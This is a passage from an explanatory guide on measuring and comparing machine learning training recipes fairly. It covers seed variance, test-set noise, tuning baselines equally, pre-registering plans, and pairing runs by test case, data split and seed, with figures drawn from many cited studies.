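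Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, found the same instability in several other language models. They fine-tuned each model with 100 seeds and scored it on test sets of 969 to 1,635 items. They also estimated test-set noise with the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the test items at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. For BERT on a sentiment task, F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, had a standard deviation of 0.111 across seeds but only 0.006 under the bootstrap. T5 was much steadier. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions had a standard deviation of 0.016 across seeds and 0.012 under the bootstrap. They did not tune each model separately, so better settings might have made some of the unstable ones steadier.

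Networks also differ more in true accuracy when the test data is unlike the training data. Jordan scored his 1,000 ImageNet networks on five test sets. The standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on the ordinary set and 0.071 on a second set built to resemble it. On three deliberately different sets, including one made up of sketches, it was between 0.18 and 0.26. With a standard deviation of 0.26, the best and worst of 50 runs would on average differ by more than a point. Scores on these sets were at most weakly correlated with each other. The strongest correlation was between the two sets that contain many sketches, where the score on one explained only 14% of the variation in the other.

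Networks can also score almost the same on one measure and very differently on another. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on MNIST with different seeds. For 100 test digits, they used a program to try to prove that no tiny change to the image could alter the network's answer. Across seeds, the standard deviation was 0.057 percentage points for accuracy and 28.9 points for the share of digits with a proof. Part of this contrast arises because they stopped each run once its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which kept the accuracies close together. But test-set noise on 100 digits could produce a standard deviation of only about 5 points, far too little to explain the spread in the proofs.

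Le and Cao repeated Jordan's split-half test with 50 inputs in each half. On MNIST the correlation between the halves was at least 96.6%, so the networks that did well really were more robust. On photographs of the surface of Mars it was as low as 31.1%. At most settings the Mars networks' scores had a standard deviation of only 5 or 6 points, which is close to what chance could produce with 100 inputs. With ten networks, a correlation of 31% is also hard to tell from zero.

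### Fine-tuned language models

Most recent evidence on language models comes from fine-tuning, and it points to real differences between runs more often than Jordan's results on image classifiers did. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had three Greek runs, one of which scored far below the other two. They concluded that training variance was roughly twice as large as the sampling error on their 1,000 questions, which was ±3.4 points. These figures are not quite comparable, because if ±3.4 is a 95% range, the matching standard deviation is about 1.7 points, compared with 4.4 for the three runs. The 4.4 is itself imprecise because it comes from only three runs, and they report a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 for it.

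The low-scoring run itself provides better evidence. It failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3% for the other two, and its score on logic questions fell to 35.6, against 56.2 and 54.0. Such a large drop reflects a difference in the network, and a larger test set would have shown it just as clearly. Other measures hardly differed. All three networks reasoned in Greek throughout, and the typical length of their reasoning was between 132 and 152 words. Using the 4.4 figure, Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated that they would need about 11 runs per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points, but they did not have the resources for either.

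Other studies found a less lopsided balance:

- *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) describes seed variation and test-set variation as the same size. The scores, which measure how closely generated text matches a reference, had standard deviations of 0.62 to 0.97 points between seeds. The 95% bootstrap interval of a single run was 1.7 to 2.0 points wide, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.43 to 0.51. On a like-for-like basis, the seeds therefore mattered somewhat more.
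- *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) concerns training from scratch. For a model with 50 million weights, most of the uncertainty in the validation loss came from the seed, even after the researchers had subtracted their estimate of the noise from the finite validation set.

A team can't predict from either result what to expect from its own recipe. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, goes further and rejects using the spread between training seeds to judge whether a difference is significant, naming *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) among the works that do so.

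Wang took pairs of networks that differed only in their training seed and compared each pair question by question with a significance test. If the networks in a pair were equally good and made independent errors, about 5% of pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. On a set of factual questions called nq, more pairs differed than expected by chance, so some seeds had produced better networks than others, as in Reimers and Gurevych's tests. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, fewer pairs differed than expected by chance, which Wang does not explain. The pairs probably share networks, so they are not independent trials, and the shortfall may be partly due to chance.

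Wang's objection is sound but incomplete. The spread between seeds on a fixed test set includes R and I but not D, so a team that relies on it alone can mistake a quirk of its test questions for an effect of the method. A significance test on one pair of networks accounts for the choice of questions but not for variation between runs. A claim about how a recipe performs on new cases must account for both sources of variation.

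### When the answers themselves are random

Language models have a source of noise that Jordan's classifiers did not. They usually pick each word at random from a list of likely ones, so the same trained network can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Image generators also rely on random draws. The seed that fixes these draws is separate from the training seed.

Wang calls the variation between a model's answers to the same question prediction noise, and the variation due to the choice of questions data noise. Averaging many answers to each question removes prediction noise but not data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model that solves half has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With one answer per problem, two such models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Averaging many answers or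 comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Per-question results also give a better measure of prediction noise than a few overall scores. In Wang's simulation, with 100 questions and five answers to each, an estimate from the five overall scores was about 500 times as variable as one from the per-question results. The per-question method works because the answers to different questions are drawn independently. It is not generally valid for training seeds, because the same trained network answers every question in a run. For Jordan's 64-epoch classifiers it was nearly right, and he used the small remaining error as his estimate of the variation in true accuracy.

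On a test with very few questions, randomness in a model's answers can move its score by several points. AIME'24, a set from an American school mathematics competition, has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports that one small model, R1-Distill-1.5B, averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 over ten sampling seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points and no retraining between runs. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, it averaged 84.9% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The larger number of problems should reduce the standard deviation only about fourfold, but it fell sixteenfold. The 0.3 is a rough figure because it comes from only three seeds, and the model may also have been more consistent on MATH500's easier problems.

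Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested models that other teams had trained from R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. One of these, Open-RS1, scored 28.9% on AIME'24, practically the same as the original, although its makers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points for their series. Only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the benchmarks, scoring 37.0% on AIME'24. Two others improved on AIME'24 but much less on the following year's 30 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, in which the models adapt too closely to the older problems. The gains could also have shrunk because of which 30 problems happened to be in each set.

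They recommend at least ten sampling seeds for tests this small. This averages out only the randomness in the sampled answers, not the effects of training each model once and testing them all on the same 30 problems.

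## Deciding what the comparison claims and what to vary

A team comparing recipes A and B on 500 photographs may need to repeat the training, re-split the data or redo the search for good settings, depending on what it wants to claim. It should therefore decide on the claim before planning any runs.

Comparisons with small test sets and small accuracy gaps are common. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical imaging. In the classification papers, the median test set had 500 images and the median accuracy gap was one percentage point. Over 80% of all the papers had the best score in bold, but only 13% of the classification papers included a significance test.

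### What "B beats A" can mean

| Claim | What the team must redraw | What may stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| This trained network beats that one | Test cases | Both networks |
| Recipe B beats recipe A at these settings | Test cases and runs | The settings |
| Recipe B beats recipe A after tuning both | Test cases, runs and the tuning search | The rules of the search: which settings it may try, and how many |

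A hospital choosing between two finished products needs only the claim about networks, because it will use those two networks and not retrained copies. It still has to estimate how they will perform on new patients. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that when someone buys access to a model and can't retrain it, the test data is the only remaining source of variation.

A claim about fixed settings suits a team that has a working training script and wants to know whether a change, such as a new kind of augmentation, helps. The team has to retrain both the current version (A) and the changed one (B), but doesn't have to retune the learning rate. The result applies only to those settings, because B might do worse than A at A's learning rate but better than A at a learning rate tuned for B.

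A paper that proposes a new method usually implies the broadest claim, since its readers will tune the method on their own data. Eve and colleagues therefore count the whole procedure as part of the method, including searching for settings and choosing which saved version of the network to keep. Under that definition, the comparison should also repeat the search with new random choices.

The team also has to say whether "better" means a higher average or more wins in single comparisons, because the two can favor different models. Eve and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and a similar language model, XLM-RoBERTa, to predict star ratings from 3,000 reviews. BERT had the slightly higher average accuracy, yet XLM-RoBERTa won about 70% to 85% of single comparisons. XLM-RoBERTa was usually a little better, but it sometimes failed to learn, and those failures lowered its average.

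### When copies of one method differ significantly

Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, measured what happens when researchers test two networks and draw a conclusion about the recipes used to train them. They retrained published methods for finding pancreatic cancer in CT scans and prostate cancer in MRI scans seven times each, and one for judging lung nodules ten times, all on unchanged data. Each retraining produced an ensemble of 5 or 20 networks that give a joint answer.

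They then compared the copies of each method with a paired bootstrap, a common test in this field. It scores both ensembles on the same redrawn test cases many times and counts how often one beats the other. This gives a p-value, roughly the chance of seeing so large a gap if there were no real difference. Since the copies came from the same method, 5% of the p-values should have fallen below 0.05, but 26 of 174 did, or 15%. The 174 include every pair in both directions, and only one direction can be significant, so the test found a significant difference in 26 of 87 pairs.

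The variance formula for the gap between two recipes explains the excess. For two copies of one recipe, D is zero, and with one run each the formula becomes

variance of the gap = 2R + 2I/n

The bootstrap resamples only the cases and keeps both ensembles fixed, so it estimates 2I/n but leaves out 2R, the variance due to real differences between runs. If scores are normally distributed, a 15% false-alarm rate implies that the omitted variance was about 1.5 times the variance the bootstrap measured. At that ratio, about 7% of p-values should fall below 0.01, and Bosma and colleagues found 6.9%.

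A larger test set would make this error worse. It would shrink 2I/n but not change 2R, so the bootstrap would be better at detecting that two particular ensembles differ. With four times as many cases, the false-alarm rate would rise from 15% to about 27%.

The size of the error depends on the recipe. In Jordan's long CIFAR-10 runs, R was so small that the same test would raise false alarms about 5.4% of the time, which is close to the intended rate. A team can't tell from one run per recipe whether its own error is large or small, but it can find out by retraining the baseline with a new seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe this retraining as the experiment's control condition because it shows how scores vary when the recipe hasn't changed.

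The same mistake affects competitions. In PI-CAI, a contest for finding prostate cancer in MRI scans, the top five scores were 0.757, 0.752, 0.752, 0.742 and 0.740. Bosma and colleagues had found that retraining their own method on a similar task gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.013. When they simulated retraining all five entries with that spread, the winner came first again only 38% of the time, compared with 20% if the ranking were random. The leaderboard is a fair ranking of the submitted networks on those test cases, but a poor guide to which method to adopt.

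### Tuning for every run, or only once

To support the broadest claim, a team would ideally repeat everything. Bouthillier and colleagues set out this ideal procedure:

1. Draw new seeds, and split the data at random into a development part and a test part.
2. Search for the best settings, using only the development part.
3. Train a network with those settings on the whole development part.
4. Score it on the test part.
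5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 k times and average the scores.

In the lower-compute procedure, the team does the search once, then repeats the other steps k times with the same settings but new seeds and a new split each time. If each search tries 50 settings and k is 10, the ideal procedure takes 510 trainings per recipe and the lower-compute one takes 60.

The cheaper average is less reliable because its k scores have something in common. If the one search happened to end at poor settings, all k scores are too low together, and averaging can't remove an error that they share. Bouthillier and colleagues express this with a correlation, ρ:

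variance of the average = V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV

V is the variance of a single score, and ρ is the correlation between two scores that share the fixed choices. If the scores share nothing, ρ is zero and the variance of the average of k scores is V/k, which falls towards zero as k grows. Otherwise the variance of the average never falls below ρV. With ρ at 0.5, the average of even a thousand runs is no more precise than the average of two fully independent runs.

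Varying more sources lowers ρ, which is why it makes the average more precise even though the single scores scatter more. Suppose a recipe's score has a variance of 1.0, of which 0.6 comes from the data split, 0.2 from the training seeds and 0.2 from the luck of the search. Real sources overlap, so this is a simplification. With ten runs, in percentage points:

| Redrawn for each run | Spread of the ten scores | Standard error the team would calculate | True standard error |
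|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Seeds and split | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Seeds, split and search | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The design in the top row is the least precise, although it looks the most precise. Its ten scores agree closely because they all share the error from one split and one search.

Bouthillier and colleagues measured this on their five tasks with up to 100 runs. Varying only the initial weights, which they describe as the predominant practice, helped little: even on the task where it worked best, 100 such runs were equivalent to about two runs of the ideal procedure. Varying only the data split was equivalent to between 2 and 10 ideal runs, depending on the task, and varying everything except the search was equivalent to between 2 and 100. The 100 runs without repeating the search took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 for the ideal procedure.

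The single-search procedure nearly matched the ideal one on some tasks, but on at least one its single search limited it to the precision of two runs, so the variation between tasks matters as much as the saving in compute. These figures also describe the average score of one recipe. In a comparison, A and B can share their splits, which cancels part of the split's error, as the next section explains, but not the random variation from their separate searches.

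### Several splits or one official test set

Many benchmarks have a fixed test set, which lets a team compare its scores directly with published ones. But more runs on that test set can't remove the error due to its particular cases. In a simulation with 100 training examples, Eve and colleagues calculated how much larger a single test set would have to be to match the precision gained by repetition. Retraining a small neural network 20 times on one split gave the same precision as a test set 2.1 times larger, and nearly all of that gain came from the first five runs. Using a new split each time matched a test set 6.7 times larger. For ridge regression, which gives the same result on every run on the same split, retraining added no precision, while new splits matched a test set 3.9 times larger.

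The benefit also appeared on real data. Splitting 500 tissue images 20 times into 400 for training and 100 for testing was equivalent to using a test set 7.6 to 11.1 times larger, depending on the network.

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, recommended a test based on a single run only for algorithms that take too much computation to run repeatedly. For algorithms that could be run ten times, he preferred a test that splits the data in half five times and trains on each half in turn, because it directly measures the variation due to the training set.

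New splits also have drawbacks. Scores from different splits reuse the same examples, so the ordinary standard error is too small. Eve and colleagues found that repeated splitting ranked two algorithms correctly more reliably than a single split did, but that significance tests within one set of splits often missed the difference. An official test set may also differ from the training data on purpose. Bosma and colleagues tested on 300 prostate scans from an outside institution. Shuffling those scans into the training data would have changed the question from whether the model works at another hospital to whether it works at hospitals already in the training data.

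A fixed split is also the right choice for studying training randomness itself. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), a study of fine-tuned image classifiers, used both varying and fixed splits. In the first design, three seeds each changed the split along with everything else. In the second, ten seeds changed only the initial weights, augmentation and batch order, so any variation had to come from training.

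For a small dataset with no established test set, it is usually worth using several splits. A team that uses only one should limit its claim to that split. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) does this well. It reports intervals from four runs per setting and states that they describe variation among those runs, not uncertainty about new photographs or new splits.

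### Giving the baseline the same tuning

Researchers often tune their new method carefully but copy the baseline's settings from an earlier paper. The baseline then loses partly because nobody tuned it. The copied settings may never have been good. Of twenty published baselines in *Automating ML for Science* (2026), ten used fixed settings with no reported tuning.

Research on optimisers for language models shows how much a poorly tuned baseline can distort a comparison. AdamW is the standard optimiser, and several newer ones were reported to reach the same loss with 1.4 to 2 times less training. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that an AdamW baseline used in many of those papers was badly tuned. Changing only its learning rate made it up to twice as fast. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and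 the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for their largest models, which had 1.2 billion weights.

A comparison can be unfair even when both methods use identical settings. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for another optimiser, Lion. Any shared value would handicap at least one of them. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, notes that the bias can favour either method, since a new method may look worse than it is when run at AdamW's settings.

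Running more seeds can't make up for poor tuning. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten algorithms that learn to control robots or play games from recorded behaviour. BCQ ranked above IQL with the published settings but below it after tuning. In 92% of algorithm-dataset pairs, scores varied more between settings than between seeds.

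Bouthillier and colleagues found that the search adds only about as much variance as the initial weights, but they compared the winners of complete searches, while Omi and colleagues compared all the settings tried, including bad ones. When Omi and colleagues looked only at the best quarter of settings, the variation was also about as large as between seeds. A reasonable search therefore reduces a large source of error to a modest one.

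One suggested practical budget is 25 to 50 trials per algorithm. In tests on robot-control tasks, most of the improvement came within that range, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) compared four optimisers with budgets of 1 to 100 trials, and the leader changed as the budget grew. AdEMAMix, which has seven settings to tune, needed far more trials than the others to approach its best result. Giving every method the same number of trials penalises AdEMAMix for being harder to tune, which is fair if users will face the same difficulty. Because the winner can depend on the budget, the claim should include it, for example "B beats A when each gets 50 trials".

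To compare seven optimisers even-handedly, Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, gave each one 50 or 100 trials per task at a fifth of the full training length, then retrained each winning setting at full length with three seeds. AdamW lost on two of the four tasks. The work took about 1,400 GPU hours and still had gaps. Ten of the chosen settings were at the edge of the range searched, so better ones may lie outside it. Each search also ran only once, so the spread over three seeds leaves out the variation between searches.

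A team that can't do this can at least try the same range of learning rates for both recipes. Poor tuning doesn't explain every gain. In *Automating ML for Science*, an AI agent improved the published baselines, but it achieved only a small part of that improvement when it could change nothing but their settings.

### Keeping the test set out of the choices

Tuning every method equally is not enough if the settings are chosen by test score. *Muon-C* (2026) compares optimisers for image generators and tries ten learning rates for each. It selects the learning rate with the best final Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of image quality for which lower is better, and reports that same score. On CIFAR-10, the new method scores 3.42 and its closest rival 3.54. Both scores probably include some good luck because each is the best of ten. That luck cancels only if both methods are equally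 noisy and equally sensitive to the learning rate.

The usual remedy is to choose the settings and the stopping point on a validation set, and to use the test set only after those choices are final. Eve and colleagues give the rule that any selection is legitimate if it uses only data from the training side of the split. Many papers may not follow this practice. Christodoulou and colleagues found that only 65% of the classification papers used a test set in their data split, and they name repeated testing on the same test set as a major cause of false claims.

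In a small dataset of 500 examples, setting aside 100 for validation leaves 400 for training, and 100 examples give only a rough guide to which settings are best. Once the team has chosen the settings, it can retrain on all 500 examples, as in step 3 of the ideal procedure. That leaves no validation data for deciding when to stop, so the team must choose the number of epochs before retraining, along with the other settings. Reusing one validation set for many choices also introduces bias, which a later section covers.

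### Writing the plan before the first run

All these choices are easier to make honestly before the scores are in. For the team with 500 photographs, a plan could be as short as this:

- Claim: B beats A on average, after 50 tuning trials each, on photographs like these.
- Tuning: one search per recipe over the same range of learning rates, judged on validation accuracy.
- Runs: ten per recipe, each with a new seed and a new split, and the same ten splits for A and B.
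- Score: test accuracy after the last epoch.
- Failed runs: they count, with whatever score they got.

This takes 120 trainings. The line about failed runs is easy to forget. In one task tested by Bolatov and colleagues, training with Lion broke down on two of three seeds, and they reported that it diverged. Reporting only the successful run would have changed the claim to how good Lion is when it works.

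*Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (Huang, 2026) gives evidence for choosing any statistical adjustment in advance. Huang trained three architectures on three image datasets, 50 times each, and tried to narrow the confidence intervals by using statistics recorded during training to account for some of the run-to-run noise. With 50 runs, adjusting for a statistic chosen beforehand, the validation loss a third of the way through training, narrowed the interval in eight of nine comparisons, by up to 8.8%. Searching hundreds of recorded statistics for the one that best matched the final scores often added more noise than it removed. Huang recommends reporting any adjustment chosen afterwards as exploratory. With only ten runs, even the statistic chosen beforehand widened all nine intervals.

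The team writes the plan when it knows least, so the runs may turn out noisier than expected, or the new method may need a setting that nobody thought of. A few pilot runs help, as long as the team leaves their scores out of the final comparison. If the plan still has to change, the team can record the change and the reason, then make fresh runs under the new plan.

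## Pairing runs by seed, data split and test case

A team that compares recipes A and B on ten data splits should use the same ten for both. If one split happens to put many blurred photographs in the test part, both recipes lose points on it, and most of that loss disappears when the team subtracts one score from the other. Statisticians call this pairing. It doesn't change the average gap between A and B, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. It can make the gap much less uncertain, as this formula shows:

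Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if A and B tend to do well together, zero if their scores are unrelated, and negative if one tends to do well when the other does badly. It equals the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, times the two standard deviations. If single runs of both recipes have a standard deviation of 0.55 points, as in the five runs of recipe A, the difference between one run of each varies like this:

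| Correlation between A and B | Standard deviation of the difference (points) |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 |

Pairing therefore helps only if whatever A and B share pushes both scores the same way. Test cases and data splits nearly always do this, but seeds often don't.

### The same test cases

Suppose the 500 photographs from the first example divide up like this, which gives A its 450 right answers and B its 455:

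| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 445 | 5 |
| A wrong | 10 | 40 |

The 485 photographs on which the networks are both right or both wrong have no bearing on which is better. B's whole lead comes from the other 15, where only one network is right.

Matching reduces the variance of the difference between the networks by twice their covariance. If each right answer counts as 1 and each wrong one as 0, the variance per photograph is 0.090 for A and 0.082 for B, and the covariance is 0.89 − 0.90 × 0.91, or 0.071. The variance of the difference is therefore 0.030, compared with 0.172 for two separate sets of photographs. Over 500 photographs, that gives a standard deviation of 0.77 percentage points instead of 1.85. Without matching, the team would need nearly six times as many photographs for each network to get the same precision.

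McNemar's test (1947) uses only the 15 disagreements. If the two networks are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour A as B, and a split of 10 to 5 or more lopsided, in either direction, comes up 30% of the time. The p-value is therefore 0.30, so the one-point lead is weak evidence that B's network is better.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a quick approximation that divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum. Here the result is 5/√15, or 1.29, which is below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. With so few disagreements, the approximation gives a p-value that is too low, 0.20. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) uses the exact coin-toss calculation for fewer than 25 disagreements. For 25 or more, it uses a corrected formula that subtracts 1 from the difference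 between the counts, squares the result and divides by the sum of the counts.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a worked example in which 20 test cases are enough to reach the 5% level. The new method is right on eight cases that the old one missed and wrong on one that the old one got right. The p-value is 0.04, and the other 11 cases don't affect it. On the 500 photographs, a lead of five cannot reach the 5% level in this test. Even if B got five photographs right that A missed and lost none, the p-value would be 0.06, the chance that five fair coin tosses all land the same way.

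Dietterich recommended McNemar's test over the common test for a difference between two proportions, and *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) repeats that advice. The proportions test treats the two scores as if they came from separate test sets. For the table above, it gives a p-value of 0.59.

McNemar's test compares two trained networks, so it leaves out how much each recipe varies between runs. A team with several runs per recipe can still match the test cases. For each photograph, it works out the share of A's runs and the share of B's runs that got it right, and subtracts one from the other. This matching becomes more valuable as runs are added. Take the earlier two-class example, with 500 cases, a 10% error rate and a few cases that favour each recipe:

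| Runs per recipe | Same test cases for A and B (points) | Separate test cases (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.48 | 1.90 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 1.30 |

The figures are standard deviations of the gap between the two averages. More runs average out the variation between runs, but not the variation from drawing a hard or an easy test set. The test set's difficulty affects the gap unless A and B are tested on the same cases.

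Matching cases helps less if the result on each case is random. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), robot arms tried to put a ball in a basket from ten fixed starting placements. One control policy succeeded in 33 of 50 attempts with its weights averaged over training steps, and in 34 of 50 attempts at the same placements without averaging. The 95% interval for the difference was −19 to 15 percentage points, about as wide as it would have been for two unrelated sets of 50 attempts, so the placement apparently had little effect on whether an attempt succeeded.

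### The same data splits

The choice of data split changes both the training and test examples, and it affects two methods' scores in much the same way. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) compares methods for training small image classifiers on ten splits with 300 test images each, with three runs per method on every split. In one comparison, the two methods' average scores had a correlation of 0.993 across the splits. If both methods vary equally, pairing by split then cuts the standard deviation of the difference to 8% of its unpaired size.

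In another comparison the correlation was 0.954 at full numerical precision but only 0.675 after conversion to the 8-bit integers that the small chips use. Pairing would still cut the standard deviation to 21% of its unpaired size at full precision and to 57% after conversion.

These correlations are high partly because each score was an average of three runs. Single runs on the same split scattered by 1.2 to 1.4 points, or about four images, and A and B don't share that scatter. With one run per split, the correlation would have been lower and pairing would have helped less. The researchers conclude that averaging over seeds matters as much as pairing.

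Bouthillier and colleagues recommend generating the splits first, training both recipes on each one, and comparing scores only within a split. But they overstate the benefit of pairing, because they give the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as the sum of the two recipes' standard deviations. It is actually the square root of the sum of their squares. For two recipes with standard deviations of 0.55 points each, that is 0.78 points, not 1.10.

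### Seeds in an economic simulator

Pairing by seed means training A and B with the same seeds and analysing the difference for each seed. It reduces the noise only if a seed that is good for A is also good for B. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found a setting where this is clearly true.

Sharma used a simulated economy of 100 households, in which a government learns by trial and error how to set taxes. In one version the government could also pay every household a universal basic income. Sharma ran both versions with the same 22 seeds for each of three government goals, which were to raise output, to reduce inequality, or to do both. For each goal, he calculated the correlation between the two versions for output per head (GDP) and for the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality:

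| Government's goal | Correlation for GDP | Correlation for wealth inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.917 | 0.681 |
| Output and equality | 0.993 | 0.963 |
| Equality | 0.951 | 0.910 |

For the combined goal, the basic income lowered the wealth Gini by 0.039. The paired 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027. When Sharma analysed the same 44 runs as if the seeds were unrelated, the interval was −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. For GDP, the paired interval was a tenth as wide as the unpaired one.

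Sharma also shows that, if both versions vary equally, a paired design with r runs in total is equivalent to about r/(1 − correlation) unpaired runs. The 44 runs are equivalent to about 1,200 unpaired runs at a correlation of 0.963, and to about 140 at 0.681.

Pairing by seed suits a simulator because the seed determines much of the economy that the government has to manage, including its starting conditions and later shocks. A seed that produces a poor economy does so for both versions, so it acts like a data split. Sharma suggests that learning strengthens this effect, because each seed seems to settle into one of a few tax regimes and adding a basic income only adjusts the policy within that regime. In support, he found that the two versions' GDP typically differed by less than 15% of the variation between seeds, though the figure for wealth inequality was 50% to 70%.

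The two versions were also nearly identical, since the only change was one extra policy for the government to set. Sharma warns that pairing may help much less when the seed doesn't control most of the randomness, or when the compared methods use the seed for different things.

### Seeds in ordinary training

A photo classifier trains on the same dataset whatever its seed, but training magnifies tiny differences in everything else. In Jordan's long runs, changing a single weight by 0.1% made two networks differ almost as much as changing the seed did. Any real change to a recipe disturbs training more than that, so runs of A and B that share a seed should be nearly as unrelated as runs with different seeds, at least in long training.

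Jordan's measurements give a rough estimate of the correlation between the scores of two runs that share their batch order and augmentation but not their initial weights. It is about 1 − (a/b)², where a is the standard deviation of the score when only the initial weights change and b is the standard deviation when everything changes. This gives 1 − (0.158/0.160)², or 0.02, after 64 epochs and 1 − (0.38/0.45)², or 0.29, after 4 epochs. Sharing batch order and augmentation therefore helps somewhat in short runs but hardly at all in long ones.

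Dufour and colleagues tested whether initial weights that do well with one batch order and training noise also do well with others. They trained an image generator from 10 sets of initial weights, each with the same 15 draws of batch order and noise, for a total of 150 runs. Two runs failed. The researchers scored the rest by FID and ranked the 10 sets of weights separately for each draw. If some initial weights were better whatever the draw, the 15 rankings would agree.

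Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings and is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For the initial weights it was 0.41. The average correlation between two of the rankings was 0.36, so the agreement was real but moderate. The best set of weights overall came first in only 5 of the 15 draws, and the worst came last in 8. Most sets were among the top three for some draws and the bottom three for others.

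They then ranked the 15 draws of data and noise separately for each set of initial weights. W was between 0.11 and 0.13, which is no more than chance would produce. A batch order and noise sequence that worked well with one set of initial weights was no better than any other with another set.

The grid covers a single recipe, so it doesn't measure the correlation between runs of A and B, but it does suggest how much pairing might help. If changing the recipe altered a run's result about as much as redrawing the data and noise, sharing the initial weights would give a correlation of about 0.36 and reduce the standard deviation of the difference by a fifth. Sharing only the data and noise would not reduce it.

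The robot experiments in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* support the same conclusion. Runs that shared a seed started from the same initial weights but used different amounts of training data. For SmolVLA, no seed was consistently better across those amounts, and for Diffusion Policy, the ranking of the seeds changed.

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) recommends training both recipes with the same seeds and assumes their scores will be positively correlated, because both should do better on easy splits and worse on hard ones. That reason doesn't apply to Du's own procedure, which uses one split and one fixed test set for every seed, so the difficulty of the split doesn't vary.

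Du also compared a recipe with itself, using the same seeds, and got a difference of exactly zero every time, with an interval from 0 to 0. This shows that the training was repeatable, but not how much noise there is in a real comparison, because the two runs can diverge even with the same seeds once B differs from A at all.

### What two runs with the same seed share

Even where a shared seed could help, two programs started with seed 42 may not make the same random choices. A random number generator produces one long sequence of numbers, which the program uses in order. Suppose network A has 100,000 weights and network B has 110,000. A uses the first 100,000 numbers to set its initial weights and starts shuffling the data with number 100,001. B starts shuffling with number 110,001, so the two runs train on different batches from the first step.

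*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns of this and recommends a separate random state for each component. For a classifier, that means separate generators for the initial weights, batch order, augmentation and dropout. B's larger network then draws more numbers from the weights generator, but its batches stay the same as A's.

Dufour and colleagues used separate random number generators for their image model's initial weights, data order and training noise. Bouthillier and colleagues could seed data handling separately, but their version of PyTorch had a single global generator for the model, so they seeded it once for the initial weights and again for dropout.

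Even with separate generators, the random numbers in paired runs can stop matching. If B's augmentation draws two random numbers per image where A's draws one, the augmentation sequences differ from the second image on. One remedy is to compute a new seed for each image from the run's seed, the epoch and the image's number. If B uses larger batches, the examples arrive in the same order but in different groups, so the gradients won't match.

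Networks with different architectures cannot start from matching weights, however the random number generators are set up. Weight number 500 in a wide network has no counterpart in a narrow one, so even if a shared seed starts both networks' weight 500 at 0.013, the two weights have different roles. If B changes only the optimiser or the learning rate, both networks can start from identical weights, and sharing the seed is then most likely to help.

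Sometimes a shared seed can't give two models the same training data, so a team has to match the data directly. In reinforcement learning, a language model generates its own training examples, so two models with the same seed learn from different texts. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared how two versions of one model, saved at different stages of training, responded to random rewards. They generated the texts once, stored them with their rewards, and trained both versions on the stored copies. They also gave both versions the same starting values for the small set of added weights that they trained. They did this 16 times.

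On the same set of stored texts, the earlier version gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later version 4.5, so better texts can't explain the difference. But the gains still varied between runs. The later version's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, which accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 points.

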